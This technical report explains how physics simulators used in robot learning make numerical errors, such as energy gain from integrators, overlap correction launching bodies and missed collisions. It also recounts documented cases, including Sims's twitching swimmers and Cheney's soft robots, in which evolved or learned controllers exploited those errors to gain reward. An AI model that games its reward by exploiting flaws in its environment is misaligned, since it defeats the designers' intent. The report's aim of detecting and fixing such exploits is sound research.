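# Which simulator numerical flaws reinforcement learners exploit, and how to find them first

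## How a physics simulator steps forward, and what counts as a numerical flaw

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move, collide and push on one another. Roboticists train controllers in simulators because trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks machines. The simulator advances a virtual world in short steps, usually of a few milliseconds, and solves the equations of motion only approximately at each step. This causes small errors. For example, a dropped ball may bounce back a little too high, or a finger may sink into a table. These errors rarely matter to a person watching, but a learning algorithm rewarded for speed or height can learn movements that depend on them. Researchers have recorded learners that gained energy from nothing or slipped through walls.

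### One physics step

A simulator's engine is the part that computes the physics. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues complain in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* that researchers use "simulator" loosely, sometimes for the engine and sometimes for the whole package of engine, robot models and tasks. Most of the errors discussed here arise in the engine.

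Most robotics simulators advance by a time step. An engine could in principle jump from each collision to the next instead, but predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, *Contact Models in Robotics*, 2023). The *Computation* chapter of the MuJoCo engine's manual breaks one step into 26 stages, most of which do one of four jobs: add up the forces, detect collisions, solve for the contact forces, or update velocities and positions.

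For example, a 1 kg robot foot is falling at 1 m/s, with its sole 2 mm above the floor. The physics step, h, is 5 ms.

The engine first adds up gravity, the torques that the motor commands call for and any other forces, and works out the acceleration a that they would cause if nothing were in the way. With the motors idle, gravity will add about 0.05 m/s to the foot's speed during the step. Next comes collision detection, which compares the shapes at their present positions. The sole is still 2 mm clear of the floor, so the detector reports no contact, and the contact solver (the part that computes the forces or impulses between touching bodies) has nothing to do. Last, the integrator computes the new velocity v′ and position x′ from the old ones:

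v′ = v + h·a
x′ = x + h·v′

The foot now falls at 1.05 m/s. Over 5 ms it travels 5.2 mm, which puts the sole 3.2 mm inside the floor.

The overlap, called penetration, is a normal by-product of moving in steps, not a coding mistake. Le Lidec and colleagues note that an engine can avoid it only by projecting bodies back out of each other, which requires extra collision checks that take a lot of computation. Engines can reduce it with less computation. PhysX, for instance, creates contact points as soon as two shapes come closer than the sum of their "contact offsets", according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*. An offset of a few millimetres would have detected this foot's contact in time, but a foot falling ten times as fast could still get through.

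The two-line rule above is called semi-implicit Euler. It differs from the textbook explicit Euler method only in moving the body with the new velocity instead of the old velocity v. MuJoCo's developers call the semi-implicit form "strictly better" and do not offer explicit Euler. They also offer several more elaborate integrators, including one added in September 2026 that merges the contact solve and the velocity update into a single operation. The choice of integrator matters because some add energy to a moving body and others remove it.

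### Hard and soft contact

On the following step the detector reports the overlap, and engines part ways over what to do about it.

A perfectly rigid floor allows no overlap, so a solver for hard contact computes the force that leaves none at the end of the step. Let f be the force pushing the two surfaces apart and u the speed at which they separate. The solver requires f ≥ 0, u ≥ 0 and f·u = 0, which mechanics textbooks call the Signorini condition. This means the floor can push but not pull, the surfaces cannot move further into each other, and the force is zero once they start to separate. If a foot is already inside the floor, the engine adds a correction to u. Clearing 3.2 mm of overlap in 5 ms takes an upward velocity of 0.65 m/s, so a foot that should have stopped is now moving upward. If the engine carries that velocity into the next step, the foot hops and keeps energy that the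 landing should have absorbed.

PhysX deals with this by computing two velocities. As NVIDIA's *Simulation* explains, one includes the correction and is used only to move the body, while the other leaves the correction out in most cases and carries over to the next step. As a result, the velocity PhysX reports for a body in contact may not match the distance the body has just moved. Many engines also cap the depenetration velocity, the speed at which the solver pushes overlapping bodies apart. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, our foot would need seven steps to come out of the floor, so "hard" contact is often less immediate in practice than the mathematics suggests. The cap keeps deep overlaps from resolving "explosively", according to the *integration parameters* documentation for Rapier, a smaller open-source engine. The Unity game engine comes with a warning that a very low cap may fail to separate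 the bodies at all.

Soft contact treats the overlap as something like a compressed spring with a damper, and pushes it out over several steps. In MuJoCo a time constant sets the pace. Suppose it is 20 ms, or four of our steps. A critically damped spring with that time constant lets a foot that arrives at 1 m/s sink about 7 mm before it turns round. Nor does the overlap vanish when the foot comes to rest. MuJoCo's modelling guide gives the resting depth, for one way of setting the parameters, as

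r = a(1 − d) / k

where a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, k is the stiffness and d, the impedance, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how firmly the contact resists. With gravity alone acting, d = 0.9 and k = 2,500 per second squared, the foot settles 0.4 mm into the floor and stays there.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. MuJoCo's developers regard hard and soft contact as two approximations to a world in which every material deforms a little, and they note that robot designers usually make the touching parts soft on purpose. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the softness should then be a property of the material. They found that MuJoCo instead sets it as a small fraction of a quantity in the solver's equations, which makes the problem easier to solve but has no physical justification. Both points can be right, since a rubber sole does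 sink under load, but the properties of the rubber should determine how far.

Simulators also approximate friction. Coulomb's law limits the sideways force at a contact to the friction coefficient, μ, times the normal force. If the foot presses on the floor with 10 N and μ is 0.8, the floor can resist a sideways push of up to 8 N, the same in every direction. Some solvers replace this circular limit with a square one because flat sides make the equations easier. In the version Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the corners of the square allow 41% more friction than the law does, and in their test a cube that should have slid in a straight line veered to one side.

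MuJoCo's contact model keeps the circular limit as an option but relaxes the Signorini condition, so a contact force can act on a sliding body even as it moves away from the surface. For rigid bodies, this creates a gap under the sliding object of about h·μ times its speed, or 4 mm at 1 m/s with our step and μ = 0.8. MuJoCo's developers call such effects small but undesirable, and argue that they no longer matter once contact is soft.

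### The engines, and why they cut corners

Three engines are common in robot learning. MuJoCo, owned by Google DeepMind, uses soft contact throughout, and its solver does not allow perfectly hard contact. NVIDIA's PhysX treats contact as hard by default and computes the forces in repeated passes over the list of contacts. Bullet, an open-source engine often used through its Python version, PyBullet, also uses hard contact and repeated passes. In *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024) counted 3,827 publications citing MuJoCo's original paper by September 2023, against 1,308 for PyBullet and 310 for PhysX, though the PhysX count covered only the years since 2021 and was rising fast.

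All three could be more accurate. A shorter step would shrink the foot's overlap, and more solver passes would bring the contact forces closer to the right answer. Both take more computing time, and training a single controller can require billions of calls to the simulator, according to Le Lidec and colleagues. A billion steps of 5 ms add up to 58 days of simulated time, and halving the step doubles the number of calls needed to cover them. MuJoCo's developers write that for this sort of work "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation", since any time saved can go into more training.

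By default, PhysX makes four position passes and one velocity pass per step. Le Lidec and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 passes to see how accurate each method could get. When they put a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube, the methods that treat contacts one at a time still failed to reach a solution within that limit, and the cubes moved unrealistically. The default solvers of Bullet and PhysX belong to this family of methods.

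Some flaws appear only in large or complex scenes. NVIDIA warns that if a crowded scene uses up the memory PhysX sets aside for contact data, the engine starts dropping contacts and joints, and reports this only in a special checking build. If the contact between a foot and the floor is dropped, the foot falls through. Unity lengthens its time step when a scene requires too much computation, and Kaup and colleagues list this among its drawbacks for learning research. Objects far from the origin of the virtual world can't be placed precisely because floating-point numbers become too coarse there.

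### The optimizers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy maps observations, such as joint angles and foot pressures, to actions, such as motor torques. After each action the learner receives a numerical reward. One run of the policy in the simulator is a rollout, and its total reward is the return. Later rewards are often discounted, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ slightly below 1. The algorithm runs many rollouts and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Evolutionary search doesn't track rewards step by step. It runs each candidate in a population through the simulator, scores it, and replaces the worst candidates with randomly altered copies of the best. The candidates may be controllers, but they may also be whole bodies, with limbs whose number and length can change. When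 the score is distance travelled, both methods credit a metre gained through a fault in the contact solver the same as a metre gained by walking.

### Four faults that look alike

Collections of odd machine behaviour often group quite different faults together. A hypothetical walking robot rewarded for distance covered can illustrate three of them, but the fourth needs a different reward.

Suppose a simulated robot learns to move by stamping. Each stamp drives a foot deep into the floor, and the solver throws the robot forward when it corrects the overlap. The robot is exploiting a numerical flaw, which is an error in how the simulator solves its own equations or detects and resolves contact. Arithmetic errors, such as overflow, are also numerical flaws.

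Now suppose that stamping gains the robot nothing, but a misplaced minus sign makes friction push a sliding foot onward instead of slowing it, so the robot learns to skate. This is a coding bug, and shortening the time step won't fix it.

In a third simulator, the code is correct and the solver is exact, but the motors respond instantly, whereas real motors take 20 ms to respond. The robot learns a rapid tapping gait that fails on hardware. This is a modelling gap, a difference from reality that would remain even if the simulator solved its equations perfectly.

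Last, a designer who wants the robot to lift its feet rewards it for the height of one foot above the floor. The robot lies on its back and sticks that leg in the air. The flaw is in the reward, since the simulated physics is correct and a real robot could do the same.

The rest of this report covers numerical flaws and coding bugs that affect motion or contact. That includes the backwards friction, but not a bug in the scoring code that counted every metre twice, since the robot would still move correctly. Soft contact is a borderline case, because the overlap is part of the equations that MuJoCo is designed to solve. When a learner exploits the overlap, it still makes sense to class it with the numerical flaws, because the learner gains from how the engine resolves contact.

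### The working test for an exploit

A behaviour counts as an exploit if removing the numerical error, while keeping the task the same, lowers its return. An odd-looking gait alone doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting an error, since a good policy may find a legitimate movement that no engineer had thought of.

A tester can check the stamping robot by running its trained policy again with, say, a shorter physics step and more solver passes. If the robot now stamps on the spot, the stamping was an exploit. The robot on its back collects the same reward as before, so its behaviour was not an exploit. The tapping gait's return falls when the tester adds a motor delay, but that fall doesn't show a numerical exploit, because the delay changes the simulator's equations. A shorter step keeps the same equations and brings the simulator closer to them.

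To keep the task the same, the policy must choose actions as often as before. If it chose a new action every 20 ms, or every four steps of 5 ms, it must do so every eight steps once the step drops to 2.5 ms. Otherwise the tester has also given the robot faster reactions. The comparison has to be between average returns over many rollouts, because any numerical difference between two simulations, however small, grows as they run, especially where there is contact. MuJoCo's developers point out that this is true of every rigid-body simulator and of real physics too. It also helps to run the same test on a second policy that walks without stamping, since almost any gait loses a little return when the physics changes. The result is suspicious if the stamping robot loses most of its return while the ordinary walker loses a few per cent.

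## How integration and contact errors produce free energy

Some numerical flaws are simple enough to analyze by hand before training a policy. The algebra shows how much energy an error can add and which movements a policy can use to gain it.

### Springs that gain energy

A spring is a good test case because many parts of a simulated robot behave like one. A motor holding a joint at a target angle pushes back harder as the joint moves further from that angle, as does soft contact as the overlap deepens. A 1 kg mass on a spring, with displacement x from its resting point and velocity v, has acceleration −w²x, where w is the angular frequency in radians per second. At w = 2 rad/s, one full oscillation takes about three seconds. Twice the total energy is v² + w²x², which should stay constant without friction.

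Explicit Euler computes both new values from the old ones:

x′ = x + h·v
v′ = v − h·w²·x

When we put x′ and v′ into the energy formula, the two terms containing the product xv cancel, which leaves

v′² + w²x′² = (1 + (wh)²)(v² + w²x²)

Every step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (wh)², which is always more than 1. Durham University's lecture notes *Harmonic motion* derive the same steady gain for a pendulum and conclude that the method is bound to fail there however small the step.

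With h = 0.01 s, one second takes 100 steps. At w = 2 rad/s, the energy grows over that second by a factor of 1.0004^100, a gain of about 4%. At w = 20 rad/s, it grows by a factor of 1.04^100, or about 50.

Fast, small movements therefore gain the most energy. A mass that peaks at 1 m/s has half a joule of energy whether it oscillates 50 cm either way at 2 rad/s or 5 cm either way at 20 rad/s. Over the next second, the slow oscillation gains 0.02 J and the fast one gains about 25 J. Shortening the step to h = 5 ms reduces the gain, but the fast oscillation's energy still grows sevenfold in a second.

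Damping can hide the flaw. If the joint also slows the mass at a rate of c·v, the energy stops growing once c exceeds w²h. For the tremble, this threshold is only a tenth of the damping that would prevent oscillation. An engineer who tests the joint with gentle movements will see nothing wrong, but if a policy shakes the joint twice as fast, stopping the energy growth takes four times the damping.

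### Why the order of two lines matters

The cure costs nothing. Swapping the order of the two lines gives semi-implicit Euler, the rule that moved the falling foot and, according to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, the default in DART, an open-source robotics engine. For the spring it reads

v′ = v − h·w²·x
x′ = x + h·v′

This rule doesn't conserve the energy exactly either, but it does conserve a close neighbour of it:

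Q = v² + w²x² − h·w²·x·v

To check that a step leaves Q unchanged, we write Q with the new values and substitute x + hv′ for x′. This simplifies to w²x² + v′(v′ + hw²x). The bracket equals the old velocity v, and v′v = v² − hw²xv, so the new Q equals the old Q.

The true energy now oscillates around a fixed level. Its highest value is at most (1 + wh/2)/(1 − wh/2) times its lowest, which allows a 2% variation at wh = 0.02 and 22% at wh = 0.2, however long the run. The bound disappears at wh = 2. Above that, the spring's energy grows without limit, and at wh = 2.1 it soon more than triples at every step. For a 5 ms step the limit is 400 rad/s, which is far above any limb's natural frequency, but a stiff motor can reach it.

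### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes one unchanging spring and one unchanging step. Robots satisfy neither condition for long.

Stiff motors can reach the limit at wh = 2. Suppose a motor with a stiffness of 50 N·m per radian holds a light finger joint with an inertia of 0.001 kg·m². Its angular frequency is about 224 rad/s, so the simulation is stable with a 5 ms step but diverges with a 10 ms one. ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a biomechanics simulator, describes the semi-implicit method as better than explicit Euler at conserving energy but unstable for stiff systems. The usual remedy is implicit Euler, which computes the new velocity from the force at the new position. It never diverges on a spring, but it divides the energy by 1 + (wh)² every step, so our tremble would lose 98% of its energy in a second. A robot that legitimately stores energy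 in springy legs would lose it in the same way. The implicit midpoint rule conserves a spring's energy at any step size, but Ascher and Reich (1997), in *The midpoint scheme and variants for Hamiltonian systems*, warn that it can also become unstable in various stiff problems.

Spinning bodies bring back the steady gain of explicit Euler. An object that tumbles freely keeps changing its axis of rotation, and a common update computes that change from the old spin:

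Ω′ = Ω − h·I⁻¹(Ω × IΩ)

Here Ω is the spin and I is the body's inertia. In *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics*, Seabra, Lopes and Pereira (2023) give this rule for their own engine, with an added term for outside torques. Without a later correction, the rotational energy rises at each step by half of δ·Iδ, where δ is the change in spin. This amount is never negative, and it is zero only when the body spins exactly about a principal axis. As with the spring, the fractional gain grows with the square of the speed, so a policy could benefit from spinning a lopsided object. One MuJoCo integrator handles these rotational forces implicitly, and a second version takes less compute because it skips part of the calculation. The changelog that PyUp mirrors recommends the second version for all new models.

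Changing the step size also breaks the guarantee, because Q depends on h. Each change means that a different Q is conserved, and well-timed changes can raise the energy a little on every swing. A policy could do this in any simulator that sets its step size by the scene's complexity, since its actions can make the scene more complex. Solvers that adjust the step size to keep each step's error within a tolerance have a related weakness. Harvey Mudd College's *Symplectic Integrators* calls them less than ideal over very long runs.

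Contact also breaks the assumption, because a contact spring can switch on or off only at a step boundary. Suppose a ball lands on an undamped contact spring with wh = 0.25. If it touches exactly at a step boundary, it leaves with 1.6% more energy than it had on arrival. If it touches half a step later, it loses about as much. Ordinary contact damping would cancel a gain of this size, but in a very bouncy scene, a policy that controls when it lands could get this extra energy on every landing.

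With the more accurate classic fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which MuJoCo offers, our tremble would lose less than a hundredth of one per cent of its energy in a second, but the simulator would have to compute the forces four times per step. The method is this accurate only while motion is smooth, and Le Lidec and colleagues note that contact inherently degrades the order of such methods. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) describes an engine built around a variational integrator, a type derived to preserve momentum and energy. When a simulated Atlas humanoid was dropped in this engine at only 65 steps a second, its feet did not sink into the floor, whereas MuJoCo was unstable at that rate and let bodies sink in by centimetres. The drawback, according to MuJoCo's documentation, is that when a robot's inertia changes with its pose, a variational integrator has to solve an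 implicit equation at every step, which takes computing time.

### Pushing overlapping bodies apart

Contact errors can supply far more energy than a good integrator's wobble, and they do it in one step. If a solver removes an overlap of depth d within a single step, the body has to move at

v = d / h

Dividing an overlap of 21.5 mm by a step of 4 ms gives a speed of about 5.4 m/s. If the body keeps that speed, it rises v²/2g, or about 1.5 m, whatever its mass.

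The depth of 21.5 mm comes from a robot benchmark in which simulated cans shot out of baskets after a robot had put them down. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the median overlap that PhysX reported as the ejection began. The cans' speed typically changed by 4.36 m/s in that step. PhysX is meant to keep most of the overlap correction out of the velocity it carries forward, but these cans clearly kept the added velocity.

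Whether the energy is free depends on how the overlap arose. A body that sinks in because it was moving can get no deeper in one step than its speed times h, so d/h can't exceed its arrival speed. At worst, a landing that should have stopped the body becomes a perfect bounce. A hopping robot would benefit a lot from that, since it could reuse the energy of each landing for the next jump, but it would gain no new energy. Overlap from any other cause isn't limited by the arrival speed. Strong motors can force a limb into a wall over many steps while the solver fails to push it back out, a scene can start with objects inside each other, or the collision detector can report an overlap that isn't there, as happened with the cans, which had been moving at a fraction of a metre per second.

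A shorter step makes this second kind worse, because dividing the same depth by a smaller h gives a higher speed. More solver passes can also make it worse, because they remove more of the false overlap. Zhou and colleagues placed a can in its basket in 300 poses, with no robot present, and counted it as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled 4 cm. With the benchmark's settings, PhysX threw it in 91% of poses at a typical 8.77 m/s. Raising the solver passes from 10 position and 1 velocity to 32 and 8 left the share almost unchanged but nearly doubled the speed, to 16.78 m/s.

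The usual remedy is to cap the depenetration velocity. A cap of 1 m/s cut the typical distance the can travelled from 155 cm to 10 cm, and at 0.1 m/s no pose threw it. The cap has to be low to work. The code example in Unity's *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* sets 5 m/s, which would barely slow a 5.4 m/s ejection. But a low cap interferes with contacts the task needs. When Zhou and colleagues left the 1 m/s cap on for whole runs, one robot-control model's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%.

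Engines can also remove only a fraction of the overlap per step. This method, Baumgarte stabilization, adds a term to the speed at which the solver separates the bodies:

added speed = β·d / h

The website of Box2D (2024), a widely used two-dimensional engine, gives β = 0.2 as an example value and describes the method as needing little computation but crude, and prone to creating energy and jitter unless carefully tuned. The body leaves at β times the speed that correcting the whole overlap in one step would give it, and its height depends on the square of its speed, so β = 0.2 reduces the can's 1.5 m leap to 6 cm. *Extending Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Differentiable Contact Models* (2021) shows the effect with a point mass that should not bounce. It bounced when the simulator corrected the overlap in one step, but not when the simulator spread the correction over four.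 The correction term acts like a spring, so a large β can also cause oscillations, according to *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025). A small β leaves bodies overlapping for longer.

Zhou and colleagues found that Bullet pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 m/s with default settings, and at 10.22 m/s after they raised its error correction to 0.8. MuJoCo's soft contact gave 1.05 m/s. MuJoCo threw the can in 5% of the 300 poses, but shortening its contact time constant from 20 ms to 8 ms raised that to 42%. Soft-contact engines are therefore safer mainly when contact is left soft, but users often stiffen it to make it look more realistic.

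The condition wh < 2 also limits the stiffness of a plain contact spring to less than 4m/h², which is 2,500 N/m for a 10 g can and a 4 ms step. A gripper pressing with 20 N would then sink 8 mm into the can. Seabra and colleagues list this as a common problem with spring-based contact, since fast or heavy bodies need strong springs, which cause instability. Counterintuitively, *ComFree-Sim* (2026) found that overlap in its own contact model grew with the stiffness setting and shrank with the damping setting in a test that dropped stacks of simple shapes onto a box.

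Box2D 3.0 combines soft contact with sub-stepping, which splits each step into several smaller ones. Its developer reports that it is more stable than the old solver in almost every respect, but that vertical stacks are slightly weaker.

### Collisions that fall between steps

A body moving at 5 m/s covers 20 mm in a 4 ms step, so a very small one can be in front of a 10 mm thick wall at one step and behind it at the next. A detector that checks only those two positions finds no contact. Whether the body gets through depends on where its steps fall. A very small body gets through half the time, and one 6 mm long gets through one time in five. Thinner walls, smaller or faster bodies and longer steps make this more likely. A learner can exploit it to take a shortcut through a barrier or reach a hand inside a closed box.

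Detecting a collision when a small body is already partway through a wall may not stop it from passing through. Simulators usually measure an overlap along the shortest route that would separate the two shapes. Once the body has passed the middle of the wall, that route leads out of the far side, so the solver pushes the body through. If the solver clears the overlap in one step, the body also gains a velocity of d/h, where d is the overlap depth and h is the time step.

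A detected contact can still be slightly wrong. *Rigid Body Dynamic Simulation with Line and Surface Contact* (2020) explains that most time-stepping simulators find the closest points between two shapes at the start of a step and extrapolate the gap in a straight line to the end. A fast-turning foot doesn't follow that line, so a corner can dip into the floor. A sole lying flat on a floor also has no single closest point, so the engine has to pick contact points by an arbitrary rule.

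One remedy is to create contacts before the bodies touch. NVIDIA's contact offsets do this, but the combined offset would have to be about 20 mm to be sure of stopping our 5 m/s body, and a wide margin gives the solver many more contacts to handle. Another remedy is continuous collision detection, which checks the body's whole path during the step but takes more computing time. Zhou and colleagues point to a stricter method from computer graphics, Rigid IPC, which guarantees that no step ends with bodies intersecting. Neither PhysX nor MuJoCo gives that guarantee.

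### Rebounds

Many engines describe bounciness with a coefficient of restitution, e. Under Newton's definition, a contact that closes at speed u separates at speed e·u. This adds no energy when a ball hits a floor, as long as e is at most 1, but it can create energy when a rigid body touches in more than one place.

A contact solver can add energy even when every contact obeys the restitution rule. For example, suppose a uniform 1 kg plank is rattling on a frictionless floor. Its left end comes down at 1 m/s just as its right end, still touching, lifts off at 0.5 m/s. With a coefficient of restitution of 1, the left end must rebound at 1 m/s. The impulse that achieves this also turns the plank and would drive the right end into the floor at 0.5 m/s. A solver that forbids this adds a second impulse at the right end, and then has to strengthen the first to keep the left end's rebound at 1 m/s.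 Together, the two impulses raise the plank's energy by a third, from 0.125 J to 0.167 J.

The energy gain disappears once the coefficient of restitution, e, falls below about 0.87, so lowering e is a simple fix, though it rules out very bouncy materials. If a designer leaves e near 1, a policy could gain energy by putting several feet down in the same time step.

Friction can cause the same trouble at a single contact. *Extending Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Differentiable Contact Models* warns that Newton's rule can raise the energy unrealistically when there is friction and e is close to 1. Suppose a rod leaning at 45° falls at 1 m/s without turning, while drifting at 0.6 m/s towards the side it leans to, and its lower tip strikes a floor with μ = 0.4 and e = 1. A solver that applies Newton's rule, and picks a friction force consistent only with the tip's motion at the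 end of the impact, increases the energy by 17%. Poisson's rule instead treats the impact as a squeeze followed by a release, and makes the release impulse e times the squeeze impulse. With this rule the rod loses 9% of its energy, but the solver has to work through each impact in two phases.

Engines also differ in how they divide an impact among several contacts. One scheme in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) resolves one contact at a time, ignoring the others, so the result can depend on the order. Seabra and colleagues tested a four-ball Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which only the ball at the far end should swing out. In both PhysX and Havok, another game-physics engine, the two middle balls moved as well. This error removed energy from the toy, so a bad rebound rule doesn't always help the learner.

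### Friction

Friction normally removes energy, so a learner gains when a simulator applies too little of it, applies it in the wrong direction, or supplies grip that the surface doesn't have. An exact treatment of rigid contact has to satisfy the Signorini condition, Coulomb's limit and the maximum dissipation principle at once. The last of these requires sliding friction to remove as much energy as Coulomb's limit allows, so it must point directly against the motion. Satisfying all three is mathematically hard, and most engines drop at least one. Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented the main methods on shared code, so that differences in the results would come from the contact models and solvers.

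*From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut, 2024) lists PhysX and DART among the engines that use a square friction limit, and notes that recent versions of Bullet have switched to the circular one. The square allows 41% more friction at its corners than the circle does. With μ = 0.8, a robot can stand on slopes of up to 39° under the circular limit, but under the square one it could manage 48° by lining up its push with a corner. Using a polygon with more sides reduces the error but lengthens the calculation.

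Drake, a simulator designed for robotics, relaxes the Signorini condition as MuJoCo does. In the hard version of this model, a sliding contact has to satisfy

normal force × separating speed = friction force × sliding speed

so the normal force pays back as lift whatever friction takes out at the end of the step. Take a small block sliding at 1 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.8. With a 5 ms step, the equations make it leave the floor at about 0.47 m/s, a hop of roughly a centimetre. The block has less energy than before, but some of its forward motion has turned into height that no real floor would give it. Le Lidec and colleagues saw their sliding cube bounce in this way, and its energy departed clearly from the correct curve. When they dragged a cube with a gradually increasing force instead, the error shrank in proportion to the time step. MuJoCo's softness blunts the effect.

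RaiSim, a simulator popular for legged robots, restores the Signorini condition but does not enforce maximum dissipation. As a result, friction no longer points exactly opposite to the direction of sliding, and the cube lost energy more slowly than it should have. A policy could use this to skid further for the same effort. But Carpentier and colleagues credit RaiSim's contact model with helping four-legged robots walk in difficult real settings, so such a flaw need not ruin a policy that seldom slides.

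Le Lidec and colleagues' walking tests support the same conclusion. They ran a simulated four-legged robot under a planning controller, which did no learning. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, the feet mostly gripped, and the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with μ = 0.3, the speeds under the relaxed models soon differed from those under the exact one. A learner can seek out the sliding that a careful controller avoids, so close agreement between contact models in ordinary walking is weak evidence of what training will find.

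Creep is slow sliding at a contact that should stay still. Soft friction resists in proportion to sliding speed when that speed is low, so a contact under steady load never fully stops. Howell and colleagues list creep among the artifacts of MuJoCo's default friction model. A robot rewarded for distance could exploit it by leaning and drifting. Stiffer settings reduce creep but make MuJoCo's equations harder to solve.

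Contact solvers that handle one contact at a time can also produce spurious forces. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube at rest, such solvers produced sideways forces at its corners that stretched the cube but cancelled out. These forces supply no energy because the cube stays still, but a reward based on contact forces would include them. Zhou and colleagues saw some objects stick to robot grippers and hang from them even when the grippers were fully open, and have not yet fixed the cause.

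Some solvers respect all three conditions. Dojo uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution through a series of slightly softened problems. This method gains little from starting at the previous step's forces, a shortcut that saves other solvers much time. Le Lidec and colleagues compared the options and concluded that every existing method sacrifices accuracy, robustness or speed.

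| Flaw | Cause | Possible gain for a learner | Made worse by | Usual remedy and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Position and velocity both updated from old values | Energy from fast, small shaking | High frequency, long step, low damping | Semi-implicit Euler; no real cost |
| Semi-implicit Euler past its limit | wh above 2 | Explosive motion | Stiff motors, light parts | Implicit Euler; drains energy from real springs |
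| Fast tumbling | Rotation updated from the old spin | Energy from twirling | High spin, lopsided bodies | Implicit treatment of rotation; more computing |
| One-step overlap removal | Correction speed d/h carried forward | A launch, or a free bounce | Deep overlap; short step if the depth is fixed | Cap on separation speed; can spoil normal contact |
| Strong error correction | Large β, or a short contact time constant | Hops and jitter | Stiff contact settings | Gentler correction; overlaps last longer |
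| Missed collision | Contact checked only at each step | A way through a wall | High speed, thin walls, small parts | Contact offsets or swept checks; more computing |
| Newton's rebound rule | Rebound speed fixed at each contact separately | Energy from clattering landings | e near 1, several contacts, friction | Lower e, or Poisson's rule; less bounce, or a two-phase solve |
| Square friction limit | Circle replaced by straight sides | Up to 41% more grip | Pushing towards a corner | More sides, or the true circle; a slower solve |
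| Relaxed Signorini condition | Normal force allowed during separation | Lift while sliding, force across a gap | Fast sliding, high μ, long step | Shorter step or an exact solver; more computing |
| Friction not opposed to sliding | Maximum dissipation given up | Longer skids | Slippery ground | Exact solver; more computing |
| Creep | Soft friction | Slow drift under load | Softer friction settings | Stiffer friction; harder equations |

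## Recorded cases of learners exploiting simulator errors

Learners have exploited several of these flaws in practice, and the earliest records are more than thirty years old. Most of the well-explained cases come from evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand stories of evolution surprising researchers, chosen from 90 sent in response to a call on the field's mailing lists. Several of the 32 are about simulator bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 stories from across machine learning. Six of these describe systems exploiting weaknesses in their environment, but only one of the six depends on an error in simulated physics.

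The strongest evidence comes from "fixed" cases, in which someone traced the behaviour to a particular error, corrected it and saw the behaviour disappear. A "diagnosed" case has an identified error but no recorded fix, and a "reported" case has only a strange behaviour and a suspicion that the simulator caused it. Even fixed cases fall slightly short of the working test for an exploit, because researchers who patch a simulator mid-project seldom rerun the old policy to measure how much return it loses.

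### Twitching swimmers

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the neural networks that controlled their joints. He bred some of them to swim. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors in fast movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy gained from these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

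The algebra for explicit Euler predicts this. The energy gained per step grows with the square of the frequency, and a small part can shake faster than a large one because it has less inertia. Simulated water also resists movement, so a creature that paddled gently would probably have lost more energy to drag than it gained from the integrator, but one that twitched fast enough could have gained more than it lost.

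Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures evolved ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics, so the case counts as fixed. The account is first-hand, since Sims is one of the 2018 paper's many co-authors, but it gives no swimming speeds and does not name the method that replaced Euler. Sims had already warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors.

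### Soft robots that got themselves a coarser step

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells of different materials, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of the physics step according to the number of cells in the robot. It used a short step for robots with many cells, which were considered likely to become unstable, and a long step for robots with few.

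Evolution reduced the robots' bodies to a few cells, which lengthened the simulator's time step. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected contact. The simulator applied an upward force to correct the overlap, and this force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the time step calculation so that cells sank into the ground less. Lehman and colleagues report that the results became more realistic, so this case counts as fixed, and it is the best explained of the recorded cases. Because the team made the changes together, nobody knows whether one alone would have been enough. Raising the minimum size, unlike the other two changes, keeps evolution from reaching the coarse time step without correcting how the floor behaves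 at that step.

The engineers had meant to choose the step size based on how much computation it required, but their shortcut made it depend on the body's shape, which evolution could change.

### Bodies that collide with themselves

Sims also bred creatures to jump. Some evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which shot them into the air. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a bug in the collision detection and response code. Sims patched this bug too.

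In other runs, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, because the program did not conserve momentum properly. When two parts of one body collide, they should push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the blow cannot move the body as a whole. If the code gets one of the forces wrong, they no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the whole body. The creature can repeat the blow indefinitely because both colliding parts are its own.

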